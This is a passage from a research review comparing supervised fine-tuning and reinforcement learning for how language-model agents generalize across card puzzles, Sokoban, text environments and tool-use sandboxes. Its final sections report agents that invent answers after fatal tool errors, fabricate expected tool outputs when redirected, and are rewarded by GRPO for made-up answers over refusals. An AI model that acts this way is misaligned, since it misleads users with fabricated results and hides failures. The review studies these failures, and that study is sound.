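| SFT, answers only | 61% | 23% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 78% | 71% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| SFT, reasoning | 95% | 90% | 86% | 80% | 26% |
| SFT, both | 96% | 93% | 89% | 84% | 29% |
| RL | 93% | 80% | 80% | 69% | 22% |

With varied prompts, the model did well when face cards counted as 5, but its score barely moved when they counted as 11, 12 and 13, the test that Chu and colleagues had used. Every hand in that test includes at least one face card, so the model must calculate with a number above 10, which never appeared in training. This unfamiliar arithmetic seems to have been a larger obstacle than the new rule. Lin and colleagues write that varied prompts resolved the failures Chu and colleagues had reported, but in this card test nearly all the improvement came from reasoning.

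Chu and colleagues' demonstrations had no such reasoning. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, identify this as one of several differences in training conditions between studies of the slogan. A model that answers directly has to find the equation before it writes anything, while one that writes out its reasoning can look up each card's value, try combinations and reject the ones that fail.

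SFT appears to beat RL in Lin and colleagues' tables, but the comparison was uneven. The reasoning in the demonstrations came from a model already trained with RL on the same task. In Sokoban, their RL gave full reward only for moves that matched the search program's, so equally good alternatives earned almost nothing. With Llama, RL reached only 43% on ordinary puzzles, which suggests that the training had gone badly. They also report no result for RL with varied prompts. They chose each method's checkpoint by its average score on the tests, including the ones with changed rules, which someone preparing for an unknown change could not do.

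Lin and colleagues also added a penalty to the loss function for differences between Llama's parameters and those of the base model. With this penalty, Llama's success with numbered moves rose from 0% to as much as 62%, while its success on ordinary puzzles fell from 92% to 77%.

### Matching the number of attempts

RL also usually trains a model on more material than SFT does. Hou, Zhang and colleagues examined this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (November 2026) by training Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 maths problems. During RL, the model made eight attempts at each problem. A typical SFT set contains one correct solution per problem, so Hou and colleagues built two larger sets, one matching RL's number of correct attempts (about 39,600) and the other its total number of attempts (about 138,000, most of them wrong).

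They also compared solutions from Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model, with solutions from the model that RL had produced. On average across 12 reasoning tests outside mathematics, the base model scored 33.8 and the RL model scored 43.8.

| Source of the SFT solutions | One correct solution per problem | Total attempts matched to RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
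| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

More data almost closed the gap when the solutions came from the RL-trained model. The best mixture, with 90% of its solutions from that model, scored 0.6 points higher than RL. That is about one standard error, and each setting had only one training run, so the result is best described as a tie. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

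The source of the solutions mattered at least as much as their number. Matching the total number of attempts added 5.0 points when the solutions came from the RL-trained model, but only 1.8 when they came from the stronger Qwen3-14B. Training several times on a smaller set of solutions, with about the same computation, gave lower scores, so the number of training steps does not explain the effect of the larger set.

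Hou and colleagues think a larger set helps because it includes rare solution methods. They had another model label the methods, and found 101 in the set with one solution per problem and 132 in the set with eight. When they removed solutions that used rare methods, the trained model used those methods less often and less successfully on new questions.

Much of the original gap may have little to do with reasoning, though. On MMLU-Pro, a test whose questions have up to ten options, the model trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1%. Even a model that reasons badly should score far higher by guessing, so the scoring program probably could not parse most of its answers. MMLU-Pro and the closely related MMLU-Pro+ account for 6.3 points of the 8.9-point gap between this model and the RL model.

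All of this evidence comes from single-turn reasoning, where the model answers a question and nothing it writes changes what it sees next. One of the 12 tests has questions about plans, but the model doesn't carry any out. Mistakes can't compound as they can for an agent, so matching the number of attempts might not be enough for SFT to perform as well as RL when the model has to act.

### A theory of planning as finding a path

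Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, offer a theory of a task that is closer to sequential decision-making. They treat planning as finding a path through a graph, where each node is a state, such as an arrangement of blocks on a table, and each edge is a legal move. The model receives a start and a goal and writes the nodes of a path one by one.

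They assume that the model's next step depends only on the goal $g$ and the current node $v$. Let $N_{g,v,k}$ be the number of times the demonstrations go from $v$ to $k$ on the way to $g$. The policy that minimises the SFT loss is then

$$\pi(k \mid g,v) = \frac{N_{g,v,k}}{\sum_{k'} N_{g,v,k'}}.$$

If eight demonstrations heading for $g$ go from $v$ to node A and two go from $v$ to node B, the trained model chooses A 80% of the time, even if both routes are equally good. If no demonstration heading for $g$ passed through $v$, the loss does not determine what the model does there, even when some demonstrations lead from $v$ to a third node and others lead from that node to $g$. SFT teaches the model which nodes occurred together, but the loss does not train it to join the two paths.

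Plain policy-gradient RL with rewards of 1 and 0 and no KL penalty amounts to SFT on the model's own successes, as Wang and colleagues prove for their setting. RL's whole advantage in that setting comes from training on these successes, which can include paths missing from the demonstrations.

In experiments with a one-layer network and a graph of 100 nodes, further SFT on the same demonstrations lowered accuracy on new pairs of start and goal nodes, while RL raised it. Without a KL penalty, RL reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but its paths became less varied until it produced only one for each pair, and its accuracy on new pairs eventually declined. A KL penalty preserved variety but limited accuracy on the training pairs.

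The theorem treats every combination of goal and current node separately, as if filling in a table, while a large pretrained model applies what it learns in one situation to many others. The theorem therefore does not prove that an 11-billion-parameter model memorizes. The equivalence also does not cover PPO and GRPO in their usual form, because they push the model away from its failures as well.

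### What survives of the slogan

The slogan is still a fair warning about one common way of training. A model that spends a long time imitating short answers under a fixed rule is likely to keep following that rule when the prompt states a different one. Jin and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both reproduced this.

It is wrong as a general claim about the SFT loss. Lin and colleagues kept the loss and changed only the demonstrations, and Qwen's success rate with renamed Sokoban moves rose from zero to between 84% and 92%. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* also suggests that SFT may generalize poorly because of the training conditions rather than an inherent inability.

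The weakness in that defence of SFT is that someone has to choose the variety in advance. Training on random move names prepared the model for new move names, but training on face values up to 10 did not prepare it for values of 11 to 13. RL reached 80% on those values without training on them, but it had started from a brief round of SFT on written reasoning, and SFT on such reasoning alone reached 86%. On Sokoban with moves named by mixed symbols, where neither method had trained on new names, RL scored 55% and SFT on reasoning scored 22%. With Llama the order was reversed, at 10% against 21%, so RL's advantage is not dependable.

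The source of the training data further limits the defence of SFT. The reasoning in Lin and colleagues' data and most of Hou and colleagues' best data came from models already trained with RL, so SFT matched RL largely by copying what RL had produced. SFT is therefore useful for passing on an ability without repeating RL, but these results still depended on an earlier RL run.

The training objective matters most clearly when a problem has several right answers. With the cards 5, 4, 10 and 7, a demonstration might give (7 − 5) × 10 + 4. The SFT loss then penalizes a model for preferring 4 + 10 × (7 − 5), while a reward for reaching 24 is the same for both. Jin and colleagues suggest that this is part of why RL restores what the model lost during SFT. This can't explain the navigation result, where RL also rewarded the model for taking the expert's action at each step. RL may have done better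 there because it trained on the model's own attempts, used fewer tokens, or kept the model closer to its base version.

No experiment on sequential decision-making has yet separated these possibilities. To do so, an experiment would train models with SFT and RL on the same variety of rules, with the same number of attempts and data from the same source, and then test them on a change that neither training run had included. Comparisons with renamed tools and with robots in unfamiliar rooms address the same question on longer tasks, but they also change several of these factors at once.

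## Training in one text environment and testing in others

Two studies from early 2026 changed nearly the whole task, rather than just the value of a king or the name of a Sokoban move. Each used RL to train a language model in one text environment and tested it in others with different goals, observations and commands. Xi and colleagues found that the training usually helped a little in the other environments, while Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that it usually made performance there worse.

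| Environment | What the agent has to do | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Find and buy a product that fits a description | Both |
| ALFWorld | Household tasks such as heating an egg | Both |
| SearchQA | Answer questions with the help of a search engine | Xi and colleagues |
| TextCraft | Craft Minecraft items from ingredients | Xi and colleagues |
| BabyAI | Reach, pick up or open coloured objects in a grid world | Xi and colleagues |
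| Sokoban | Push a box onto a target | Liu and colleagues |
| ScienceWorld | Laboratory tasks, such as finding out whether a substance conducts electricity | Liu and colleagues |

Both studies used GRPO with eight attempts per task. Xi and colleagues trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, and Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### Small average gains with Qwen models

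In the training environment itself, Xi and colleagues measured gains of 15 to 79 points. The largest was the 3B model's on ALFWorld, where its score rose from 13.2 to 91.8. In the other environments the average gain was 3.3 points for the 3B model and 3.4 for the 7B model. These are the 7B model's changes, with the held-in gains on the diagonal:

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Held-out average |
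|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Score before training) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

The averages hide a lot. For the model trained on BabyAI, the held-out average is

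$$\frac{-18.34 - 1.78 + 5.62 + 1.57}{4} = -3.23,$$

which looks like a mild loss. In fact two of the four scores rose, one barely moved, and the WebShop score fell from 28.59 to 10.25, a loss of almost two thirds. The 3B model did nearly the reverse after the same training. Its WebShop score rose by 13 points and its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5, also a loss of two thirds, yet its held-out average was +1.4.

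The averages also depend heavily on BabyAI. Every 7B model trained in another environment improved on BabyAI, by 10.6 points on average, and excluding it would reduce the overall held-out gain from 3.4 points to about 1.7. Xi and colleagues attribute the easy gains on BabyAI and TextCraft to how little background knowledge they require. BabyAI is also the only one of the five environments that lists the valid commands at every step, so an agent new to it is unlikely to word a command incorrectly. ALFWorld returns only "Nothing happens" after an invalid command.

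Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 18.5 points, and a convincing explanation is that both environments depend on searching. Xi and colleagues print an example in which the untrained model pastes the whole shopping request into the search bar and gets irrelevant products, while the SearchQA-trained model searches for the key details and buys the right item. Not all training taught this skill, since a model trained in ALFWorld kept sending almost the same query on a SearchQA question and getting the same results.

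Changes of two or three points may well be chance, since BabyAI has 90 test tasks and TextCraft 100, and Xi and colleagues give no error bars. The conference version of their paper, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, calls the transfer "unstable", which fits the table better than "weaker", the word used in the March version.

### Easy and hard tasks

Transfer within an environment was much stronger. Xi and colleagues split each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones by how often the untrained 7B model solved them. Training that model on easy WebShop tasks alone raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, compared with 81.4 when it trained on the hard tasks.

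The study concludes that hard tasks are generally better to train on. This holds for the 7B model in four of the five environments, but for the 3B model in only two. A likely reason for the difference is that GRPO needs some successes to learn from, and the 3B model solved only 2.3% of the hard TextCraft tasks before training.

Training on easy tasks before hard ones worked better than the reverse order in nine of ten comparisons, and better than a random mixture in seven. It gave the best score of any schedule in five.

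Training also made the agents quicker. After training on easy BabyAI tasks, the 3B model took 4.2 turns per task, down from 10.8, and wrote about a quarter as much text.

### A second training environment

Xi and colleagues then trained each 7B model in a second environment, covering all 20 ordered pairs. The models mostly kept what they had learned, losing an average of two points in the first environment. That is a small loss for fine-tuning, and RL may cause less forgetting because it trains the model on its own output. The largest drop was in TextCraft, from 80.9 to 71.6 after training on SearchQA.

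The paper also states that sequential training matches or exceeds training in the second environment alone, but its full results are less favourable. The two-stage model scored higher in the second environment in only 5 of the 20 cases and was 2.3 points lower on average. In one case, a model trained on ALFWorld and then on BabyAI scored 75.6 on BabyAI, 13 points less than a model trained only on BabyAI.

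The order made a large difference in environments the model had not trained in:

| Training order | WebShop | TextCraft | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI, then SearchQA | 33.7 | 40.6 | 24.1 |
| SearchQA, then BabyAI | 44.4 | 25.0 | 14.1 |

Based on the TextCraft and ALFWorld scores, Xi and colleagues suggest that starting with the forgiving environment works as an easy-to-hard curriculum. WebShop scores favor the opposite order by almost 11 points, so a curriculum explains only part of the result. A simpler pattern is that training on BabyAI second tended to lower held-out scores. Adding it after TextCraft cut the WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0.

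Training on five environments one after another led to about the same final performance as training on a random mixture of all five. The order had little effect on the final scores, although Xi and colleagues tried only a few orders. During sequential training, performance dropped most on ALFWorld and SearchQA.

Training in a second environment barely increased transfer to the rest. Over all 20 pairs, the average change in the three remaining environments was +3.8 points, compared with +3.4 after training in one environment. Two environments may be too few to produce general skill. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four sets of tool-use tasks rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of training environments increased from zero to almost 2,000, with the steepest gains between 10 and 500. More tasks are a poor substitute for more environments, since *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement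 Learning* (2026) found that adding tasks brought almost no improvement when there were few environments.

### How the agents failed

Xi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort failed attempts into eight types of error, including misread instructions, commands the environment could not interpret, faulty logic and stopping at the wrong time.

In every setting, more than 10% of failures were due to "confirmation bias", in which the agent concluded without checking that it had found the answer or finished a step. In SearchQA, guessing instead of searching caused 23.8% of failures after training in SearchQA and 21.2% after training elsewhere, so training in the same environment did not eliminate the guessing.

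The difference was clearest on WebShop, where forgetting or contradicting earlier actions accounted for 4.3% of failures among agents trained on WebShop and 21.9% among agents trained in other environments. The agents trained in other environments also failed far more often, so they made more than five times as many of these errors.

### Mostly losses with a Llama model

Liu and colleagues wanted to know which training environments least harm a model's performance in other environments. They prepared two starting models instead of using the released Llama model, because it almost never succeeded on WebShop or ScienceWorld and its scores there could hardly fall any further.

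The first had 20 steps of RL on WebShop, which brought its success rate there to 34.4%. ScienceWorld stayed near zero even after long RL training, so for the second they used SFT on a mixture of data. It combined expert demonstrations from ScienceWorld with runs that the first starting model had produced in ALFWorld and WebShop, in the ratio 19 to 3 to 1. Each starting model then had 150 steps of RL in a single environment. The scores are success rates averaged over three runs and over the last four saved checkpoints, with held-in scores in parentheses:

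| Starting model | Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop start | (before this training) | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | |
| | ALFWorld | (73.0) | 15.2 | 14.0 | |
| | WebShop | 10.8 | (58.0) | 12.8 | |
| | Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | (48.5) | |
| SFT start | (before this training) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| | ALFWorld | (82.5) | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| | WebShop | 17.0 | (67.0) | 9.0 | 13.8 |
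| | Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | (49.8) | 13.0 |
| | ScienceWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | (38.2) |

Sixteen of the 18 held-out scores fell. The other two, both on Sokoban, rose by up to 1.5 points. The average loss was 9.5 points from the WebShop start and 4.4 from the SFT start.

### What makes a good training environment

Training on Sokoban or ScienceWorld hurt performance in other environments the least, and training on ALFWorld hurt it the most, at least when training started from the SFT model. Similarity between environments doesn't seem to explain this. ALFWorld and ScienceWorld both involve moving through rooms and handling objects, while Sokoban is an abstract puzzle, but the ScienceWorld score was 13.0 after training on Sokoban and 10.0 after training on ALFWorld.

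Liu and colleagues propose two properties that fit the ranking better. State information richness is how much the agent has to read at each step, measured in characters. Planning complexity is how long and uncertain the path to the goal is, measured by the average number of steps, with each failure counted as 50 steps. The last column adds up each training environment's ranks on the held-out tests, so a lower score is better.

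| Training environment | Characters per state | Average steps | Sum of ranks, SFT start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

With four environments and two properties chosen after the results were in, a pattern like this would be easy to find by chance. Liu and colleagues call the evidence "indicative rather than conclusive". The measures are also rough. The starting model failed at most tasks in every environment, so the average number of steps mainly reflects how often it failed, and only 1.5 steps separate ALFWorld's "medium" complexity from ScienceWorld's "high". The richness measure has a different problem. In the Sokoban prompt they print, the positions of all the objects take up about 400 characters, so a total of 3,114 makes sense only if it includes the rules of the game,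 which are the same at every step and give the agent nothing new to process.

Liu and colleagues tested whether Sokoban and ScienceWorld did less damage because the model had learned less from them. They trained on Sokoban for twice as long, until the held-in gain reached 68 points, more than ALFWorld had produced. By their ranking, Sokoban still did the least damage of the three environments available to both starting models. But from the SFT start, the extra training lowered the ScienceWorld score from 13.0 to 9.7, slightly below the score after training on ALFWorld.

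### Adding distractions

A stronger test changes one property and keeps the task the same. Liu and colleagues varied richness by adding irrelevant text to the observations during training. ALFWorld gained objects such as a cracked bowl near the sink, WebShop gained advertisements and unsuitable products, and Sokoban gained rubble in places the player could not reach.

| Starting model | Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary training | With distractions |
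|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop start | ALFWorld | WebShop | 15.2 | 23.8 |
| WebShop start | WebShop | ALFWorld | 10.8 | 17.8 |
| WebShop start | Sokoban | WebShop | 15.0 | 24.8 |
| WebShop start | ALFWorld | Sokoban | 14.0 | 11.2 |
| SFT start | WebShop | ALFWorld | 17.0 | 25.8 |
| SFT start | ALFWorld | WebShop | 30.5 | 30.3 |
| SFT start | Sokoban | ScienceWorld | 13.0 | 13.0 |

Across all 15 held-out comparisons, distractions added about three points on average, and they cost little in the training environment. That is cheap and useful. But 14 of the 15 scores remained below those of the starting model, so the method reduced the damage without producing positive transfer. (The paper's percentage improvements for the WebShop start are larger than its own formula gives. From the printed scores they should be 20%, 22% and 30%, not 33%, 36% and 43%.)

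Liu and colleagues take the result as causal proof that richness matters. But the added text made the observations vary at random as well as making them longer, and the variation alone might have taught the model to ignore irrelevant details. Varying the move names had a similar effect in Lin and colleagues' Sokoban experiments. Adding the same fixed paragraph to every observation would have separated the effect of length from that of variation.

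The amount of text also needs tuning, because too little had no visible effect and too much made the task hard to learn. Liu and colleagues advise increasing it until the held-in score starts to drop, which can be done without access to the eventual test environment.

### Reasoning switched on and off

Liu and colleagues repeated the runs without a chain of thought in either training or testing. This often made little difference in the training environments, and from the SFT start the gain on Sokoban rose from 36 to 61 points. But it lowered 13 of 17 scores in held-out environments. The worst case was the model trained on ALFWorld from the SFT start, which scored 30.5 on WebShop with reasoning and 1.0 without.

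Three of the four exceptions were on Sokoban. For example, after training on WebShop from the WebShop start, the Sokoban score was 17.8 without reasoning and 12.8 with it.

Liu and colleagues think that a model that has to write out its reasoning is less likely to learn shortcuts that work in only one environment. Their comparison cannot confirm this, because they do not report how well the models performed without reasoning before fine-tuning. If those models could barely use WebShop without reasoning first, then fine-tuning did not cause all of the fall to 1.0.

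Other evidence casts some doubt on the idea that reasoning is what transfers. In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, another group (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to reason before acting, then tested them both normally and when forced to name an action immediately. The models' actions improved together in both tests. Reasoning helped throughout, but its advantage did not grow with training, even on unseen types of task. When they replaced the model's reasoning with text that pointed to a different action, later checkpoints were more likely to ignore the text. So a good part of what looks like better reasoning is a stronger tendency to go straight from the prompt to an action.

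They tried to weaken that habit by leaving the action out of the training loss in 30% of examples, so those examples trained only the reasoning. With GRPO, Qwen3-4B's success on unseen ALFWorld task types rose from 44% to 52%, and Qwen3-8B's from 86% to 89%. This is a much smaller change of setting than moving from a kitchen to a web shop, because the environment was already familiar.

### What an SFT warm-up protects

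Comparing the two starting models also shows how SFT before RL affects later losses. The relevant difference between them is whether their SFT data included the test environment.

| RL training | Test environment | In the SFT data? | Change from WebShop start | Change from SFT start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | 34.4 → 15.0 | 38.3 → 34.0 |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 10.8 | 21.9 → 17.0 |
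| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 14.0 | 14.1 → 9.8 |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 12.8 | 14.1 → 9.0 |

SFT made skills in the covered environments much more durable, even though the ALFWorld and WebShop demonstrations were the model's own runs and Liu and colleagues had not filtered out the failures. Skills in the one environment left out of SFT became more fragile. The score there was no lower right after SFT, but it fell once RL followed.

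The protective effect is large and appears in every comparison. The only evidence of harm is two drops of four to five points, both on Sokoban. They justify using a broad SFT mixture but not avoiding SFT.

### Why the two studies disagree

WebShop and ALFWorld are the only environments the studies share, which allows a direct comparison:

| Training → test | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama, WebShop start | Llama, SFT start |
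|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld → WebShop | 15.3 → 21.9 | 28.6 → 34.3 | 34.4 → 15.2 | 38.3 → 30.5 |
| WebShop → ALFWorld | 13.2 → 23.1 | 26.6 → 24.1 | 25.8 → 10.8 | 21.9 → 17.0 |

Three of the four Qwen results are gains and all four Llama results are losses, so the difference in which environments each study averaged over explains only part of the disagreement. Xi and colleagues' averages include BabyAI and TextCraft, where almost any training helped, and Liu and colleagues used neither.

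The starting checkpoints explain some of the Llama losses. The released Llama model could hardly use WebShop, and the WebShop starting checkpoint reached 34.4% only through the training it had just received. When ALFWorld training cut that score to 15.2%, the model lost some of this newly learned skill but still did better than the released model. The fall on ALFWorld from 25.8% to 10.8% can't be explained this way, because neither the released model nor the WebShop starting checkpoint had been fine-tuned on ALFWorld.

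The base models probably matter too. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) reports that RL on Sokoban improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's results on WebShop, whereas Liu and colleagues' Llama models got worse on WebShop after training on Sokoban. Some Qwen gains may require very little learning about the world. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model to predict what it would observe next in ALFWorld. Its success rate at household tasks rose from 11.5% to 37.3% when accurate predictions were rewarded, and to 30.4% when coin flips decided the rewards instead. The share of steps without a valid action fell from 63% to 20%, and the model stopped getting stuck in loops.

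A model that wastes most of its turns on invalid commands can improve a lot just by issuing fewer of them. If RL in one environment reduces invalid commands in others, the improvement will look like transfer. Liu and colleagues' models had less to gain in this way, because their prompts listed the permitted commands in all four environments, while Xi and colleagues' prompts listed them only in BabyAI.

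Changing only the prompt can shift a baseline score by more than fine-tuning shifted most held-out scores in either study. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 26.6% of ALFWorld tasks without a list of commands in Xi and colleagues' tests. In Che and colleagues' tests, it solved 11.5% with the list and 0.02% without it. WebShop scoring also differs, since Xi and colleagues give partial credit and Liu and colleagues count only complete successes.

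The most plausible reading is that RL in a single environment improves general habits that help in other environments, such as writing valid commands and not repeating oneself, but weakens skills that the training doesn't use. Which effect is larger would then depend on how much the starting model can improve those habits and how much of those skills it has to lose. Testing this would require training both released models in the same environments with the same prompts, which neither study did.

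### Do agents come to depend on listed commands?

BabyAI lists the valid commands at every step, and Xi and colleagues suggest that this causes the collapse on WebShop after BabyAI training. In their explanation, the agent comes to depend on the list, reasons less about the longer term and then cannot produce valid commands without one.

Their own results make this doubtful. The 3B model trained with the same lists and improved by 13 points on WebShop. The 7B model improved slightly in TextCraft and ALFWorld, which supply no list either. The Llama models got worse even though they had a list in both training and testing, so performance can drop without the list being taken away.

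In a Stanford course project, two students tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on BabyAI, once with the list at every step and once with only a few fixed examples of commands. The BabyAI score rose from 0.273 to 0.321 with the list and to 0.323 without it. When the students removed the list at test time, the model trained with it scored 0.273, compared with 0.281 for the other trained model and 0.188 for the untrained one, so training with the list had evidently not made the model unable to work without it.

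The students also tested transfer to ALFWorld, where both trained models and the untrained one scored 0.013, or about one task in 80. Adding a BabyAI-style list to the ALFWorld prompt made no difference. They conclude that the lack of a list did not cause the low scores and that the model had learned to act on the nearest plausible object, which works in BabyAI but not in a task with several stages. In one run, the model had to heat an apple, found none in the fridge, took a potato instead and got stuck trying to use it.

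This is weak evidence about the original collapse, which happened to the 7B model on WebShop. The students tested the 3B model on ALFWorld, where a score of 0.013 could hardly fall further. They also did only one training run per condition, and the gain on BabyAI was only five points. Their project does show that a small model can learn BabyAI as well without the list as with it. Nobody has yet retrained the 7B model without the list and tested it on WebShop.

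## Tool-using agents when tools are renamed, broken or reordered

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained agents in one small, fixed environment and then changed one element at a time, because moving to a whole new environment changes many elements at once. Their agents use tools, which are functions that a model calls by writing a name and arguments. A program runs the function and adds its output to the prompt, and the model then writes another call or a final answer.

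The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in two ways, with SFT on clean demonstrations and with GRPO. The 12 tools look up places in Beijing. Three of them form a loop, where one finds a place's coordinates from its name, another finds its phone number from its coordinates, and the third finds its name from its phone number. Others find districts and categories or calculate distances and ticket prices. To locate the place with phone number 00001433, the agent has to call `caller_id_lookup` to get its name and then `search_map_coordinates` to get its coordinates. Tasks take one to six tool calls. The researchers replaced the real names and phone numbers with random strings so the model could not answer from memory. The 880 test tasks used different places from the 6,050 training tasks.

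The ratios in Lv and colleagues' appendix imply that the success rate in the unchanged sandbox rose from 29% before training to 82% after SFT and 91% after RL, although they describe both trained models as near-perfect there.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| A tool's name | `get_adult_cost_by_name` becomes `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`, or just `Tool_r6t7` |
| The meaning of a familiar name | `get_adult_cost_by_name` now calculates only service fees, and a tool with a new name gives the ticket price |
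| A rule | An adult ticket costs a tenth of the full price instead of half |
| A reply goes missing | A lookup returns an empty value with no error message |
| A reply redirects the agent | A tool answers that it is obsolete and names the tool to use instead |
| The order of dependence | Names now lead to phone numbers, where phone numbers used to lead to names |
| Whether the task can be done | A necessary tool returns a fatal error and no other tool can replace it |

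### Names and descriptions

Replacing a tool's name with a synonym had a limited effect on success rates. When Lv and colleagues renamed one tool at a time, the SFT model's success rate was between 75% and 82%, depending on the tool, compared with 82% before renaming. The RL model's success rate did not fall when they renamed the distance calculator or the coordinate lookup.

The SFT model had much more trouble when a tool kept its familiar name but its description changed. In one test, it often called the tool even though the new description forbade that use, which Lv and colleagues call symbolic anchoring. In another, it tended to go back to the old pricing rule. For a ticket with a full price of 100, it would answer 50 when the description in the prompt gives 10. The RL model made fewer wrong calls in the first test and usually followed the new rule in the second.

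The paper gives each loss as a percentage of the same model's score in the unchanged sandbox. Converting the losses into success rates gives a more favourable picture of SFT:

| Test | Before training | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged sandbox | 29% | 82% |
| Familiar name with a new meaning | 21% | 41% |
| Redirection to another tool | 27% | 45% |
| Reversed order | 27% | 59% |
| Impossible task, share refused | 12% | 0.2% |

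After SFT, the model therefore scored higher on all three kinds of changed but solvable task, although it lost a larger share of its score when the tools changed than it had before training. Training lowered the model's absolute score only in the refusal row.

Lv and colleagues also write that robustness declines as training continues. Their SFT figures show this decline only up to the first saved checkpoint. The familiar name with a new meaning lowered the model's score by 68% after 200 steps and by 50% after 800.

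The RL model was better at interpreting tool descriptions and replies, but this advantage did not extend to users' requests. When a request was surrounded by irrelevant background, the RL model's success rate fell from 91% to 61%, while the SFT model's fell only from 82% to 75%. With vague or colloquial requests, the RL model succeeded 75% of the time and the SFT model 78%.

### Replies that contradict the plan

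Both models did worse when a tool returned an empty reply. An empty reply looks like a valid answer, so the agent has to infer that something went wrong and try another tool. Lv and colleagues score this ability as $e^{-(n-1)}$, where $n$ is the number of invalid attempts with the old tool, so one failed attempt scores 1, two score 0.37 and three score 0.14. Both models adapted less well as training continued.

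The RL and SFT models behaved differently under redirection, when a tool call returned a message suggesting a different tool. The RL model switched to the suggested tool and carried on. The SFT model often treated the message as confirmation that its call had worked, made up the expected result and continued with its original plan. This lowered its score by 45%.

A likely reason is that every reply in the clean demonstrations showed that the preceding call had worked. The model had to copy names and numbers from the replies, but never had to check whether a reply contained an answer. During RL, the model made invalid calls, received basic error codes, and lost reward when it ignored them. The two models therefore differed in the replies they had seen as well as in their training objective, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the SFT loss caused the result. Chu and colleagues' comparison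 of SFT and RL had a similar problem, since the rule in the prompt never changed in their demonstrations.

### When the steps run the other way

In training, the agent can get a place's coordinates from its name with one call. In the reversed version, a new tool, `search_tel_by_name`, turns the name into a phone number, and the agent needs a second tool to turn the number into coordinates. The documentation in the prompt states the new order. Both models performed much worse on this test, and both often acted as if the old order still applied.

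Reversing a tool also gives it a new name, so some of the SFT model's loss may come from the names. The names explain the RL model's loss less well, because that model coped with new names elsewhere. It also did better than the SFT model when Lv and colleagues moved the whole task from map searches to medical registration, which changed every tool name but kept the order of the steps. When they added a tool that combined two steps into one, the RL model used it. RL therefore seems to have taught the model to choose tools by what they do, but not to adapt when a different piece of information comes first.

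### Impossible tasks and invented answers

Lv and colleagues made tasks impossible either by removing a necessary fact from the request or by making a necessary tool return a fatal error when no alternative existed. The right response is to stop and tell the user. Another language model read each conversation and judged whether the agent had refused.

Both trained models rarely refused. After a fatal error, the SFT model typically gave an unsupported answer without mentioning the error. The RL model often acknowledged the error, with words such as "It seems the tool is not available", but then invented an answer. This behavior, called forced completion, is arguably the more worrying failure, because the model's own text already contains the information needed for an honest reply.

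The reward in this experiment was

$$R = 0.8 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.2 \times \text{format}.$$

Every training task had a correct answer, so an agent that stopped early always gave up the 0.8. An error during training meant the agent had made a bad call and could still succeed with a better one. Continuing after an error is therefore the best policy in training, and the reward doesn't distinguish errors the agent can fix from errors it can't.

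Adding impossible tasks without changing the reward would not teach the agent to refuse them. An invented answer in the required format scores 0.2, plus 0.8 if it happens to match the expected answer, while a refusal scores at most 0.2. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, seven invent a well-formatted answer and score 0.2 each. The eighth refuses in plain text, without the marker for a final answer, and scores 0. GRPO then gives each invented answer an advantage of 0.38 and the refusal an advantage of −2.65, so the update makes refusing less likely. If the reward gave 0.8 for correctly refusing an impossible task, the best policy would be to refuse whenever the probability that the task was impossible exceeded the probability that the agent would succeed by continuing.

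This account fits the RL model's behaviour, but Lv and colleagues did not test it by training with a different reward. The failure also occurred in the SFT model, which was trained without a reward. Its refusal rate on fatal errors fell from 12% to almost zero, since no demonstration ended in a refusal.

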